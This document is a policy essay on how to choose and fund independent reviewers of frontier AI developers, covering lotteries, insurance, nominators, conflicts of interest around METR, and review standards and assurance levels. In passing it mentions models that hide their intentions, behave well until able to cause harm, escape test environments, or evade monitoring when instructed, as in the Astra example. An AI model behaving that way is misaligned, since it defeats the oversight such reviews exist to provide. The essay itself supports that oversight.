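A lottery also limits the damage from licensing a bad reviewer, because a company can't choose the most lenient one on the list every year. A governing party could still license reviewers friendly to it, but in a pool with five independent reviewers, it would have to add five friendly ones to get a friendly review half the time.

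To avoid assigning reviewers work outside their specialism, the overseer can hold a separate lottery for each subject and admit only those who have shown they can do that kind of work. It should publish the requirements before it knows who will apply, because an official could otherwise write them to fit a favourite. The winner could also hire specialists for parts of the job.

But separate draws make each pool smaller. If only METR and Apollo could examine whether a model deceives its developers, the lottery would be a coin toss, and alternating them on a published schedule would work about as well. They might also have too few staff to do every review. Apollo's current review of OpenAI uses six people for four months, or two person-years. Repeating it at six developers would take 12 person-years, most of a year's work for Apollo, which had about 15 to 20 people in January 2026. A levy could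 pay for more reviewers, but training them would take time.

### Choice by a liability insurer

Weil would require developers to carry liability insurance and let the insurer arrange the review, using its own experts or an independent group. Government would set the minimum cover and check that insurers could pay claims, so officials would not need to judge the model or the reviewer. The developer would still choose its insurer, but the insurer would have a reason not to be lenient, because it would have to pay claims if it underestimated the risk.

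Insurers have set good precedents. In 1894, fire insurers backed the founding of what became Underwriters Laboratories because they needed honest assessments of electricity. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) reports that American Nuclear Insurers keeps nuclear engineers on its staff, inspects power plants and adjusts premiums to reflect what it finds. Trout works for a company that underwrites AI risk, though the company did not fund the research.

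Insurers for frontier developers could be hard to find. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions*, citing the Financial Times, reported that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked governments for permission to limit their liability for mistakes by AI agents and chatbots. Trout concludes from conversations with insurers that a few might offer up to a few hundred million dollars of catastrophe cover, for a premium of about 6 to 10 per cent of the maximum payout. He expects the market to fail for cover much above $500 million.

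Even an insurer that offers more cover has little reason to worry about losses above its limit. Suppose a developer has a $2 billion policy and its model has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $1 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $1 billion a year, but the insurer's expected payout is only $2 million. A review that led to changes halving the risk would be worth $500 million a year to society and $1 million a year to the insurer. If the review cost $5 million, an insurer that considered only its expected payouts would not buy it.

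Weil accepts that an insurer has no more at stake than a paid auditor if a catastrophe would bankrupt it. He would therefore require insurers to disclose their risk assessments, hold them liable for false ones, and keep public oversight of the most extreme risks. He also argues that the same precautions often prevent both ordinary and extreme harms, citing the Hugging Face attack, where weak safeguards and broken containment could have led to something much worse. This overlap helps less with a model that behaves well until it can do enormous damage, because insurers would have no smaller claims to learn from first.

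Insurers' record on pricing new risks is mixed. Trout found that they have managed fairly well with dangers they knew about but could not measure precisely, including nuclear accidents. The terrorism losses of 11 September 2001 and business losses from the COVID-19 lockdowns surprised insurers, but governments had not foreseen those either.

Cyber insurance is perhaps the closest comparison, and a discouraging one. Researchers who wrote a paper on its history argue in Lawfare that liability insurers are unlikely to price AI risks in a way that makes developers safer. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* adds that the cyber market took about 20 years to mature and never developed a way to verify what its customers were doing. An insurer that can't price a risk accurately can still refuse cover until a developer takes specific precautions,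 but it needs a competent reviewer to check them.

Trout would prefer to require a few frontier developers to carry at least $2 billion of cover for named catastrophes that insurers usually exclude. He would ban pure captives, insurers that a company owns and that cover only that company. Otherwise the largest developers would insure themselves and choose their own reviewers again. He hopes the requirement would push developers to form a mutual, an insurer owned by its policyholders, as nuclear operators have done. If they refused, government could threaten to make insurers provide the cover jointly.

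A mutual insurer gives developers a reason to watch each other, since they all pay if one of them has a disaster. Some of the largest American law firms insure themselves this way (Oxford Law Blogs, 2025). But the developers would own the organisation that picks their reviewers. They might agree to be strict with a reckless rival and still share an interest in keeping standards low for everyone.

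Trout says that if courts decide liability by asking whether a company followed normal industry practice, an insurer that covers the whole industry could limit claims by keeping that practice undemanding. He therefore prefers strict liability, under which a developer pays for the harm it causes however careful it was.

### Several nominators

The governing party, the opposition, the developers and a national science academy could each name one member of a review panel, and those four could choose a chair. Each nominator could pick someone it trusts, but none would control the panel. Similarly, in commercial arbitration, each side often names one arbitrator and those two choose a third. Nobody seems to have worked out such a panel in detail for frontier AI, though Koivula and Tlaie want both industry and civil society to have input into the nonprofit that runs their fund.

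The nominators need different interests. If the governing party and the developers both want fast releases, their nominees hold two of the first four votes and need only one more to choose the chair. Members may also see themselves as delegates of whoever nominated them and defend a position instead of examining the evidence.

Nominators may trade favours, too. The governing party and the opposition might agree to accept each other's weak candidates. Requiring a larger majority doesn't necessarily prevent this, because each additional person whose vote is needed can ask for something in return.

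A lottery can make deals over the appointment less attractive. Each nominator puts forward several qualified people, the others reject anyone they find unacceptable, and an official draws the reviewer's name from those who remain. A nominator can then promise not to block a candidate but can't promise anyone the job. Separate public votes on each candidate would also make a package deal easier to notice. Neither measure would stop a party from trading its consent for a vote on an unrelated tax bill.

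### Strike lists

In many labour disputes, a neutral agency sends the two sides a list of arbitrators, and the sides take turns striking names until one remains. This lets each side exclude the people it trusts least without letting either choose its favourite.

A strike list could protect the public, but only if the overseer uses its strikes to oppose the company. In the earlier example, the five IVOs would report two, four, six, eight and ten serious deficiencies on the same evidence. The company strikes the two strictest. If the overseer wants a thorough review, it strikes the two most lenient, leaving the one that would report six. But if the overseer answers to an administration that also wants an easy review, it strikes the IVOs that would report four and six, leaving the one that would report two.

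Letting each side strike names also puts reviewers with a track record at a disadvantage. METR has published findings that developers didn't welcome, so a company might strike it and accept a newcomer whose strictness nobody knows. Reviewers who want regular work may learn to avoid offending either side rather than to be accurate. Allowing each side only one or two strikes from a longer list would reduce this pressure, but there may be too few frontier AI reviewers to fill such a list.

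### California's redistricting commission

California combines several of these methods to choose the citizens who draw its electoral districts. Legislators have an obvious interest in where the boundaries go, so the state gives them only a limited role. The California Code's *Citizens Redistricting Commission Selection Process* (2021) sets out the steps:

1. The state auditor removes applicants with conflicts of interest, such as recent candidates, party officials and lobbyists.
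2. A panel of three independent auditors, whom the state auditor also draws by lot, selects 60 finalists. Of these, 20 belong to the largest party, 20 to the second largest and 20 to neither.
3. The majority and minority leaders in each chamber of the legislature may each strike two people from each group. They can remove 24 in all, which leaves at least 36.
4. The state auditor draws eight commissioners by lot, three from each of the two party groups and two from the third group.
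5. Those eight choose six more, two from each group. At least five of the eight must agree, including two from each major party and one from neither.

According to the commission's summary, *2010 CA Citizens Redistricting Commission*, 30,000 people applied in the first round, and the panel interviewed 120 of them. The leaders used all 24 strikes, according to the state's page *Citizens Redistricting Commission (CRC)*. Each remaining Democrat or Republican then had a one in four chance of being drawn, and each remaining candidate from neither party had a one in six chance, so no leader could promise anyone a seat. A deal was still possible over the last six seats, but the commissioners had to fill them in public meetings.

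Strikes can greatly change a commission's membership, even though nobody can use them to appoint anyone. In the 2020 round, legislative leaders struck seven of the 14 Latino finalists, and none of the first eight commissioners drawn was Latino. The USC Schwarzenegger Institute's *Redistricting Commission Diversity Report* concluded that the draw would probably have included at least one Latino commissioner without those strikes.

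### The same steps for AI reviewers

Suppose a legislature copies this procedure to choose a panel of AI reviewers. Brundage and colleagues counted only a few hundred people in the field. If there are 300, half of them apply, and two-thirds of those applicants are ruled out because they recently worked for a developer or own shares in one, 50 candidates remain. That is fewer than the number of finalists' places, whereas California had 500 applicants for each place, so the legislature's screening panel could not choose among the candidates.

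The legislature could use a smaller version of the procedure. Screeners would choose 15 finalists, five from each of three political groups. Each major party's leaders would then strike one person from each group, leaving nine. An official would draw one person from each group, and those three would choose two more to form a panel of five.

Suppose that only three of the 15 finalists, one in each group, can judge tests of a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks. If the strikes fall at random, each specialist has a three in five chance of surviving them and then a one in three chance of being drawn, or one in five overall. The chance that the draw includes no specialist is 0.8³, or about 51 per cent. The first three members could then use one of their two choices to add a specialist if one was still available, but either party has just enough strikes to remove all three specialists.

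Parties would also be the wrong groups to balance. District boundaries decide which party wins seats, so a commissioner's party is a reasonable guide to how they might lean. Opinion on AI risk doesn't divide so neatly by party. The FRONTIER Act has sponsors from both parties, and SB 813 passed with almost no opposition. A panel balanced by party could still consist entirely of people who think current safeguards are recklessly weak, or entirely of people who think the danger is exaggerated.

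The legislature could group candidates by their opinions on AI risk instead, but candidates could change what they say to get into a smaller group. Professional background is easier to check. The legislature could group candidates by field, such as model testing, cybersecurity and accident investigation, and require the draw to include someone from each. Party balance might still reassure voters, but the pool is too small to balance everything at once.

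California's procedure may be better suited to choosing the people who assign reviewers than to choosing the reviewers themselves. The first commission included a bookshop owner and a former director of the US Census Bureau, and the first eight members received training in demographics and mapping software. Citizens like these could supervise a lottery or hear a company's objection to a reviewer without being able to test a model, so they could come from a much larger pool than the reviewers.

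The reviewers would have to be in office before a dispute arose, because choosing them could take longer than the company takes to act. California's first round took a year from the opening of applications to the choice of the last six commissioners. OpenAI released Astra less than four weeks after announcing that it might have reached the Critical threshold.

### Comparing the designs

| Design | Company influence | Party influence | Expertise | Cost |
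|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competing licensed reviewers | High, because the company chooses and can switch | Through licensing | Likely to grow with demand | Review fees, plus an overseer able to check technical work |
| Lottery and levy | Low once the pool is set | Through licensing and control of the levy | Good only with separate draws by subject | About 0.05 per cent of AI capital spending under Koivula and Tlaie's plan |
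| Liability insurer | Moderate, but high if captives are allowed | Low | Good if the insurer hires well, with little incentive to study extreme risks | Premiums of perhaps 6 to 10 per cent of the maximum payout |
| Several nominators | Limited to the company's share of nominations | Shared between parties, but open to deals | Depends on whom they nominate | Modest, though appointments may be slow |
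| Strike lists | Can block reviewers but not appoint them | High if a party controls the public's strikes | May exclude people with a strong record | Low |

The lottery reduces the company's influence the most, but it depends on an honest licensing body. Several nominators, or a procedure like California's, could choose that body so that no single party controls who enters the pool. Insurance would work better as a supplement to the lottery than as a replacement, because insurers have reason to examine the harms they would pay for, while reviewers with public or pooled funding could concentrate on larger harms. A company could keep the right to object to a reviewer for a stated reason, but also letting it reject reviewers without giving a reason would be risky while some subjects have only two or three qualified reviewers.

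## Who counts as independent when most experts know one another?

A body that assigns reviewers by lot has to decide who may enter the draw. The field is small, and many people in it have worked for a developer or have friends who do. Disqualifying everyone with a connection would leave hardly anyone to draw, but ignoring connections altogether could let a company's former managers review their own decisions.

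### Which ties matter

A conflict of interest, in MIT's *Financial Conflicts of Interest in Research Policy* (2025), can be any situation in which financial or other personal considerations could compromise a researcher's judgement. MIT tells its researchers to avoid or mitigate perceived conflicts as well as real ones. Six kinds of tie could bias a reviewer of AI companies:

- fees, such as those Anthropic pays Accenture;
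- equity, meaning shares or options in a developer, which former employees often keep;
- employment, either a past job at a developer or the hope of a future one;
- shared funders, such as a donor who supports the reviewer and owns part of the company;
- personal relationships, from marriage to an old friendship;
- shared beliefs, for instance about how dangerous AI is.

Established professions are strictest about equity. A US federal judge must step aside if the judge or the judge's spouse owns even one share in one of the parties. Accountants may not own shares in a listed company they audit, but they may take a fee from it if the fee doesn't depend on the result.

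The usual remedy for employment ties is a waiting period. American accountants who once worked for a company can't audit any period in which they worked there, and members of an audit team generally have to wait a year before taking a senior financial job with the client.

Marriage often disqualifies people too. *Editorial standards and ethics*, the rules of the AI news site Transformer, bars a reporter whose spouse works for an AI company from covering that company directly, but allows the reporter to write about the wider industry. Friendship is harder to regulate, but accountants still have to consider it. In 2016 Ernst & Young paid $9.3 million to settle US charges that its auditors had grown too close to executives at two clients, through a friendship in one case and a romance in the other.

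Small fields tend to manage ties between experts rather than forbid them. Open Philanthropy, a large charitable funder now called Coefficient Giving, acknowledged in its *Conflict of Interest Policy Summary* that its grant investigators often had close ties to other funders and grantees in their fields. It gave the investigators a special responsibility to deal with conflicts, such as a grant to a friend or partner.

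Beliefs rarely disqualify anyone. Judges don't have to give up a case because of their judicial philosophy. The US National Academies, which advise the government on science, usually balance strong opinions on a committee with other opinions.

There is also precedent for relaxing conflict-of-interest rules when experts are scarce. The US Food and Drug Administration can let a scientist with a financial conflict sit on an advisory committee if its need for the scientist's expertise outweighs the conflict, and it publishes the waiver.

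### Rules for AI auditors

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage and colleagues propose rules like those for accountants. Individual auditors should have no direct financial stake in the companies they assess. Their firms should keep auditing separate from consulting and avoid relying on any single client for a material share of revenue. People who move between a developer and an auditor should wait out a cooling-off period. A public register should list auditors' affiliations and financial stakes.

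AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, overlaps with these rules. According to Brundage and colleagues, it emphasizes independence, bars payment that depends on results, and requires evaluators to disclose potential conflicts, including financial dependence on a company.

The revenue rule would be hard for specialists to meet. Other industries often limit the share of a firm's annual fees that can come from one client to 10 or 15 per cent. A firm that reviewed six frontier developers for equal fees, and had no other clients, would get almost 17 per cent of its income from each. It would need seven such clients to get below 15 per cent and 11 to get below 10 per cent, but there aren't that many frontier developers. Brundage and colleagues therefore suggest that AI may need a higher limit, though they don't propose a number. A large consultancy would meet the rule easily because most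 of its clients have nothing to do with frontier AI.

They make two other exceptions because experts are scarce:

- The lead auditor may not hold any direct equity in the company under audit, but other members of the team may hold some if they disclose it.
- A recent employee of a developer may work as a subcontractor on a narrow technical question where a long cooling-off period would exclude too many people.

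Any departure from normal practice needs a justification and prominent disclosure. The equity exception is practical because shares in a private company are hard to sell at short notice, but it is risky because a junior member of the team might do the test on which the conclusion rests. The subcontractor exception has a similar weakness. Brundage and colleagues admit that a lead auditor could be a front for a subcontractor who does all the real work, but argue that this could happen under any conflict rules. They suggest making lead auditors sign their findings, which has improved results in financial auditing.

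| Tie | Usual treatment in other fields | Proposal for AI auditors |
|---|---|---|
| Fees | Allowed if they don't depend on results | The same, with a limit on reliance on one client |
| Equity | Disqualifies judges and auditors | Disqualifies lead auditors; others disclose |
| Employment | Waiting periods | Cooling-off periods, with narrow exceptions |
| Shared funders | Disclosure, if anyone asks | General disclosure of financial ties |
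| Personal relationships | Spouses often disqualified, friends sometimes | No specific rule |
| Shared beliefs | Ignored, or balanced across a committee | No specific rule |

Evaluators helped write the proposed rules for their own profession. The rules cover money and jobs in detail but barely mention friendships and beliefs, which were the main subject of the accusations evaluators faced in September 2026.

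### The accusations against METR

On 12 September Dario Amodei named METR as an example of the evaluators he wanted inside every frontier developer. He had a commercial interest in the idea, because a respected reviewer's approval would help Anthropic sell its models and a rule for every developer would bind its rivals.

Critics soon objected that METR was too close to Anthropic and to effective altruism, a movement that tries to calculate how to do the most good and has heavily funded research on AI's dangers. Kevin Bass, who writes on Substack, alleged that METR depended on a donor with a stake in Anthropic. Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted* reported that his post on X had almost 5 million views, but did not check whether the allegation was true. The Blaze's *Anthropic entrusts its AI oversight to globalist cronies* (2026), an openly partisan article,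 repeated other claims from the New York Post. Some of these claims are much better supported than others.

METR seems to have grown out of a group led by a former housemate of Amodei. It began as a team within the Alignment Research Center, which Paul Christiano led, and became independent in 2023, according to Infobae's *Quién está detrás de METR* (2026). Christiano and Amodei both used to work at OpenAI. *Anthropic is not being consistently candid*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, confirms that the two shared a group house with Holden Karnofsky while they were technical advisers to Open Philanthropy, which he led. But Beth Barnes has run METR since it became independent, and Christiano's old living arrangements are a weak reason to doubt her.

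METR's leaders have ties to effective altruism. Barnes has appealed for donations on the movement's forum, and METR lists among its supporters Longview Philanthropy and Effektiv Spenden, two funders with roots in the movement. The Blaze pointed to Barnes's links with the movement as a student, and to the Oxford background of METR's chief scientist and several of its staff, though studying at Oxford proves almost nothing.

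Anthropic has such ties as well. Karnofsky works there and has disclosed that he is married to its president, Daniela Amodei, who is Dario Amodei's sister. *Anthropic is not being consistently candid* reports that Dario was an early signatory of a pledge to give away part of his income. It also reports that, when it was written, the head of the Centre for Effective Altruism sat on a trust with significant formal power over Anthropic. These ties show that Anthropic and METR come from the same social world, but they don't give METR a financial reason to protect Anthropic.

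**Bass's claim that METR depends on money from Anthropic's shareholders is unproven.** He argued that the Anthropic shares of Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, help to fund Good Ventures (Moskovitz's foundation) and Coefficient Giving, and that both support METR. Moskovitz has confirmed that the shares are "entirely in our foundation" and bring him no personal benefit. Coefficient Giving's chief executive denied that the shares had gone to his organisation. METR's list of supporters includes neither Good Ventures nor Coefficient Giving, though it ends with "many others" and includes pooled funds, which combine money from several donors.

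The list does include two funders with a different link to Anthropic. Jaan Tallinn, whose money largely funds the Survival and Flourishing Fund's grants, led Anthropic's first funding round in 2021. Eric Schmidt, who co-founded Schmidt Sciences, took part in the same round. If they still own shares, METR has donors who would gain from Anthropic's success.

Such an incentive could be large. Forbes put the stake Moskovitz gave away at up to 0.8 per cent of Anthropic, which would be worth about $7.7 billion at the company's May 2026 valuation. A review that lowered Anthropic's value by 1 per cent would take about $77 million off a stake of that size, more than the $71 million METR had raised in six months. But METR's staff would not lose that money themselves, and nobody has produced evidence that a donor tried to influence a review. METR also has a variety of donors, so it may be able to do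 without any one of them.

**METR, which assesses AI companies, has disclosed that "some METR staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies".** It also shared a research centre, Constellation, with AI company employees. Gyges (2026), who quoted the disclosure in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argued that METR would probably have to recuse itself under accountants' rules, because an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally count as conflicted.

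This is the critics' best point, and the Ernst & Young case supports it. But METR's disclosure does not show which employees had which ties, or whether they worked on reviews of Anthropic. Under accountants' rules, METR might only have to keep certain people off certain reviews.

### METR's position

METR has never accepted funding from AI companies and does not accept donations "made by or at the direction of frontier AI company employees". It promises to reduce conflicts of interest where it can and to disclose the rest in its reports. It receives some government money through the UK's AI Security Institute and a contract with the European Union's AI Office.

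METR seems to have become stricter. In *elizabethbarnes's quick takes* on the Effective Altruism Forum, METR's founder once wrote that METR was open to donations from individual employees of AI companies, as long as they were not senior decision-makers and such donations stayed below half of METR's funding. She also wrote that METR was "definitely not immune from conflicting incentives".

The current ban leaves a small gap. If an Anthropic employee gives to a pooled fund and the fund's managers choose METR, the employee has arguably not directed the donation. METR could ask pooled funds to exclude such money from their grants to METR.

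Access to models is a bigger problem than donations. Anthropic's criteria for evaluators rule out operational as well as financial dependence. But METR uses free tokens from developers for its general research and engineering as well as for evaluations, so losing them would disrupt more than the review of one company. Any embedded evaluator also seems unlikely to be operationally independent of the company whose offices and systems it uses.

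### What the ties show about METR's findings

None of these ties shows that a particular METR finding was wrong, and METR's record does not settle whether it is independent. It published unwelcome findings about OpenAI, but OpenAI is Anthropic's main rival, so a suspicious reader could take them as further evidence of favouritism. It agreed with Anthropic's main conclusion about sabotage in 2025 but disputed some of the reasoning, as either an honest reviewer or a friendly one might do.

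The critics allege two biases that would push METR's findings in opposite directions. A reviewer who wants to protect Anthropic would tend to understate the danger from its models, while one who believes that AI could destroy humanity would tend to overstate it. Depending on the review, the two biases could cancel out or reinforce each other. For example, METR could exaggerate the dangers of AI generally while treating Anthropic as the company most likely to handle them well.

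METR's November report on Anthropic's research is hard to interpret for this reason. METR found that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, and that AI probably accounted for most of the acceleration. This supports Amodei's argument for a legal speed limit on AI that improves itself. In a letter to a British parliamentary committee, Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland broadly agreed with the findings and accepted that Anthropic's redactions make it hard for others to verify METR's work (White, 2026).

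METR's ties matter mainly because outsiders can't check the evidence themselves and have to decide how far to trust the people who saw it.

An overseer with full access could test for bias directly. It could remove the companies' names from transcripts and test results, then ask METR's reviewers and some reviewers without ties to Anthropic to grade the same material. If METR's reviewers graded Anthropic more leniently once they knew whose model it was, that would be good evidence of favouritism. A reviewer who has spent months inside Anthropic would recognise its systems, so the overseer couldn't disguise everything, but it could disguise many individual tests.

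A belief that reviewers share may influence which questions they ask more than what they find. METR studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their most advanced AI agents. Someone who thinks this risk is fanciful might accept all of METR's measurements and still prefer to spend the money on checking for fraud, political bias or harm to children. METR is free to choose its subject, but a public body shouldn't adopt METR's priorities just because METR has the most expertise.

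### The Trump administration's suspicions

Eastland reported for Bloomberg that many safety reviewers' links to effective altruism had threatened to make third-party evaluators a "nonstarter" with Trump. She described the movement's supporters as generally in favour of slowing AI development, which Trump opposed. David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former AI adviser to Trump, had called outside assessments "pseudoscience".

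Trump signed the accord anyway. Some of the groups likely to do the reviews had also met with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a unit of the Commerce Department. Suspicion of effective altruism was evidently not a permanent obstacle, but it could return when the administration dislikes a finding.

A rule that barred effective altruists would politicise the choice of reviewer, because it would exclude people for an opinion about AI. A fair rule would also have to exclude anyone who has called the danger a hoax. That would leave few experts, since people who understand frontier models usually have a view on whether the models are dangerous. Officials would also have to decide who counts as a member of a movement that some people support without joining, which would make the rule much harder to apply than a ban on reviewing a spouse's employer.

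### Accounting and security firms

Accounting, consulting and security firms have fewer ideological ties, and they already handle confidential information for large clients. Many have no public position on whether AI could cause a catastrophe, so politicians might find them easier to accept.

Some large accounting and consulting firms have commercial ties to AI companies. In 2024 PwC, one of the four largest accounting firms, became a reseller of OpenAI's ChatGPT for businesses. In December 2025 Accenture and Anthropic announced a joint business group, with plans to train about 30,000 Accenture employees to use Claude. Accenture therefore has a stake in Claude's reputation beyond its fee for evaluating Anthropic's safeguards. Brundage and colleagues recommend strictly separating auditing from consulting. That rule would probably bar Accenture from formally auditing Anthropic unless it gave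 up the joint business.

Specialist firms can charge fees without selling other services. Under Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), Apollo generally asks its clients to pay a fair market rate. It refuses pay that depends on the outcome, accepts no other grants or investments from companies it evaluates, and recuses staff who have a financial interest in one. This makes Apollo less reliant on donors with strong views about AI, but more reliant on clients. METR has made the opposite choice, relying more on donors and less on clients. A pooled levy would reduce both kinds of reliance, but reviewers would still depend on companies for access.

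Large firms may also lack the necessary skills. Checking whether a control was switched on resembles ordinary auditing, but judging whether a model is hiding its intentions does not. Brundage and colleagues suggest that large professional firms work with specialists, as subcontractors or in a consortium. A large firm could lead the review while METR examined the model. But if nobody at the large firm could challenge METR's reasoning, the firm would be the kind of front that Brundage and colleagues warn about, and critics would soon notice that METR had done the work.

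### Panels balanced by political outlook

Government could also accept that reviewers have opinions and choose a panel with a mixture of views. American law already requires federal advisory committees to be fairly balanced in the points of view they represent.

Political balance can take up places that technical experts need. Suppose only two members of a five-person panel can judge whether OpenAI's monitors would catch a deceptive model, and these two disagree and come from opposing political camps. The other three can't follow the argument, so they may side with the expert whose politics they share. The panel would then split along party lines over a technical question, even if neither expert had been thinking about politics.

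Political balance among reviewers is more useful when they are judging political content. Forum AI's *AI Companies Can’t Grade Their Own Homework* proposes testing models for political bias with thousands of questions on contested topics, and calls for assessors with no financial stake in the outcome. Forum AI works in this area, so it has a commercial interest in demand for such tests. Still, a panel drawn entirely from one side would be a poor judge of whether an answer about abortion was slanted. There is much less reason to expect a conservative and a liberal to disagree about whether a model broke out of a test environment.

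A politically mixed panel could instead help choose the questions and leave the testing to specialists. That would limit how much METR's beliefs influence what gets reviewed, without having the panel vote on measurements.

Sceptics could also help design the tests. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors record their questions, measures and criteria for success before they know the results. If METR and a sceptical expert agreed in advance what result would count as alarming, the expert could not easily blame that result on effective altruism. This would work for planned tests, but not for an investigation like the one into the Hugging Face attack, where METR discovered many of the important questions only after it began reading the agents' messages.

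## Who should write the standards, and what should they ask?

Whoever writes the standard for a review settles part of the outcome before the reviewer has seen any evidence, because the standard defines which results count as alarming. A reviewer could have judged the release of Astra by applying OpenAI's own framework, by weighing the model's benefits against its risks, or by applying a limit that outsiders had set beforehand. Each standard requires different facts and leaves the reviewer with different decisions.

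### OpenAI's own framework

To check whether OpenAI followed its Preparedness Framework, a reviewer needs the version in force on each date, the internal document that set the Critical security standard, a list of the work OpenAI stopped and the work it continued, and a record of who approved the release. Almost all of this is written down, so two reviewers who disagree completely about the dangers of AI should usually reach the same answer.

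A compliance check still requires some judgement, for instance over whether OpenAI had "specified" its Critical safeguards in time. But lawyers and auditors routinely answer such questions about what a text means. Daniel King, of the think tank the Foundation for American Innovation, compares a compliance check to a professor glancing at an essay to see that it is complete and on topic, which is much quicker than judging its argument.

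The drawback is that a company can pass by promising very little. Suppose one developer promises to halt all work on a Critical model and halts nine-tenths of it, while another promises to "consider appropriate measures" and holds a meeting to do so. The first developer would fail despite being more careful, and the second would pass, so after a few such reviews every developer would learn to promise less.

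The FRONTIER Act limits this only slightly. The version before the U.S. House of Representatives would have the Under Secretary set minimum requirements for safety frameworks and review them every year. A framework would have to explain how the developer identifies its risk thresholds, but the bill doesn't limit how high those thresholds may be. A developer that significantly changed its framework would have to publish a justification within 30 days after the change. If OpenAI had deleted its duty to halt work the day before it classified Astra as Critical, a compliance auditor might have found nothing wrong.

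### Benefits against catastrophic risk

The bill sets a different test for the IVOs that would review the largest developers. They would decide whether a company achieves "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", meaning precautions good enough that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. They must consider how likely and how large the benefits and the risk are.

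For Astra, the reviewer would have needed a forecast of the benefits to businesses, defenders and ordinary users, estimates of how likely the model was to contribute to a catastrophe and how much that would cost, and evidence of how far the safeguards reduced that risk. Suppose the reviewer expected $20 billion of benefits in the first year and thought a catastrophic attack would cost $5 trillion. If the chance of such an attack was 1 in 1,000, the expected loss would have been $5 billion and Astra would have passed. If the chance was 1 in 200, it would have been $25 billion and Astra would have failed. No existing test can distinguish between those two probabilities for an event that has never happened.

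Better measurement would still leave the reviewer with several choices that no experiment can settle:

- whether OpenAI's profits, foreign users' gains and an American lead over China count as benefits;
- how to weigh deaths against money or convenience;
- whether to give a catastrophe more weight than its expected cost;
- whether to compare the release with a world that has no such model, or with one where a rival releases something similar next month.

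Voters and parties disagree about these questions. A reviewer who values a lead over China at $100 billion would approve Astra on either estimate of the risk, and one who ignores that lead might not. An administration that wanted faster releases could get them by licensing reviewers who gave the answers it preferred.

The bill also defines benefits more broadly than the risks they are weighed against. All anticipated benefits seem to count, but a catastrophic risk must involve a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of property damage. If criminals used Astra in 10,000 attacks costing $500,000 each, the $5 billion of damage would not count against Astra.

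A model could also pass without a cheap, obvious precaution. In the example with an expected loss of $5 billion, a $100 million safeguard that halved the loss would be worth having, but Astra would pass without it because its benefits would still outweigh its risk. British safety law avoids this problem by requiring employers to reduce risks as far as is reasonably practicable, even when the work is already worth doing.

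Supporters like the test because it is flexible. Fathom praises the bill for setting one public standard without fixing a single testing method in law, and King argues that technical criteria written for today's models would soon be wrong. They are right about methods, but Congress could leave those open and still decide how much risk is acceptable. As the bill is written, each IVO could decide that for itself. The Under Secretary could narrow the differences by setting minimum requirements for assessments, with advice on licensing from expert panels, but then an appointed official would be making a political decision.

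### A limit fixed in advance

Outsiders could instead set a limit before anyone knows which model it will affect. They might ban public access to any model that can produce a working attack on a fully updated browser within 48 hours without expert help.

In OpenAI's test, Astra took 41 hours in total to attack the official browser release, so it would have broken a 48-hour limit but not a 40-hour one. OpenAI presumably ran this test without the public version's restrictions, because the public version refuses to write exploits. If nobody could get past those refusals, the public version might have come nowhere near breaking the limit. Irregular's less alarming results also came from different test conditions. The limit would therefore have to specify the tools, the target and whether the safeguards are on. Otherwise, each side would cite the test that suited it.

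The reviewer would still have to judge whether the testers tried hard enough and whether the test resembled real use. But whoever chose 48 hours instead of 40 would make the main value judgement, which is how much capability the public should have. An elected body could debate the number of hours in public without knowing which company would gain.

A fixed limit has disadvantages too. Developers may train their models to pass the test, progress can make the test meaningless, and the people who write the limit can overlook a danger. A limit on browser attacks would have missed Astra's ability to evade some monitoring when testers instructed it to. A fixed limit could also block the public release of a model that helps defenders much more than attackers.

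| Standard | Facts the reviewer needs | Judgements left to the reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| The company's own framework | Rules in force on each date, internal standards, records of work and approvals | What vague promises mean and whether a departure was serious |
| Benefits against catastrophic risk | Expected benefits, likelihood and cost of a catastrophe, effect of safeguards | Whose benefits count and how to weigh them against lives and rare disasters |
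| A limit fixed in advance | Results of specified tests on the version the company wants to use | Whether testing was thorough and how to treat borderline results |

Legislators should probably decide how much danger is tolerable, with technical experts turning that decision into tests and limits and reviewers applying them. Reviewers would still check companies' own promises, which may go further than the law requires. Legislators may be uncomfortable choosing a number, but if they don't, an unelected IVO will.

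### How deeply the reviewer looks

A standard must also specify how much work the reviewer does before reaching a conclusion. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how confident an auditor can be.

| Level | Typical duration | What the auditor does | Feasible now? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Tests several versions of a system from outside, with a limited amount of internal information | Yes |
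| AAL-2, moderate | At least several months | Examines systems and company practices, reads internal records, interviews staff in several departments and repeats some internal tests | A near-term goal for leading developers |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | Has full access to models' internal workings and can pursue any concern | No |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Monitors systems, hardware and management closely enough to detect active deception | No |

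Auditors at the lowest two levels can catch honest mistakes but are less likely to catch fraud. At AAL-4, they could rule out any deception serious enough to change the conclusion.

By duration alone, Transluce's six-week project at OpenAI would fit AAL-1, and Apollo's four-month project might fit AAL-2. But both examine much narrower questions than the risk from the whole company, which Brundage and colleagues expect audits to estimate better at each higher level. METR's work at Anthropic probably comes closer to AAL-2, because METR can consult staff and use internal tools more freely.

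Brundage and colleagues warn of several ways an auditor can describe one system accurately but still reach the wrong conclusion about the company. The auditor might examine only the best-behaved version. For example, an auditor who tested only the public version of Astra could correctly report that it refuses advanced cyber requests, even though OpenAI's staff and a small group of testers used versions that didn't. The company might also change a system's tools or filters after the audit. Auditors should therefore list the conditions under which their findings hold, and withdraw the findings when those conditions change.

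An assurance level describes how confident an auditor is in its findings, not how safe the model is. An auditor could be highly confident that a model's safeguards are terrible. The levels also don't settle how much risk is acceptable. The difference between confidence and acceptable risk matters politically because a government can weaken a review through either one. It can raise the risk limit, which opponents will notice, or it can leave the limit alone and give reviewers two weeks instead of six months, which is harder to notice. If a law fixes only the limit, the government can still cut the time for review.

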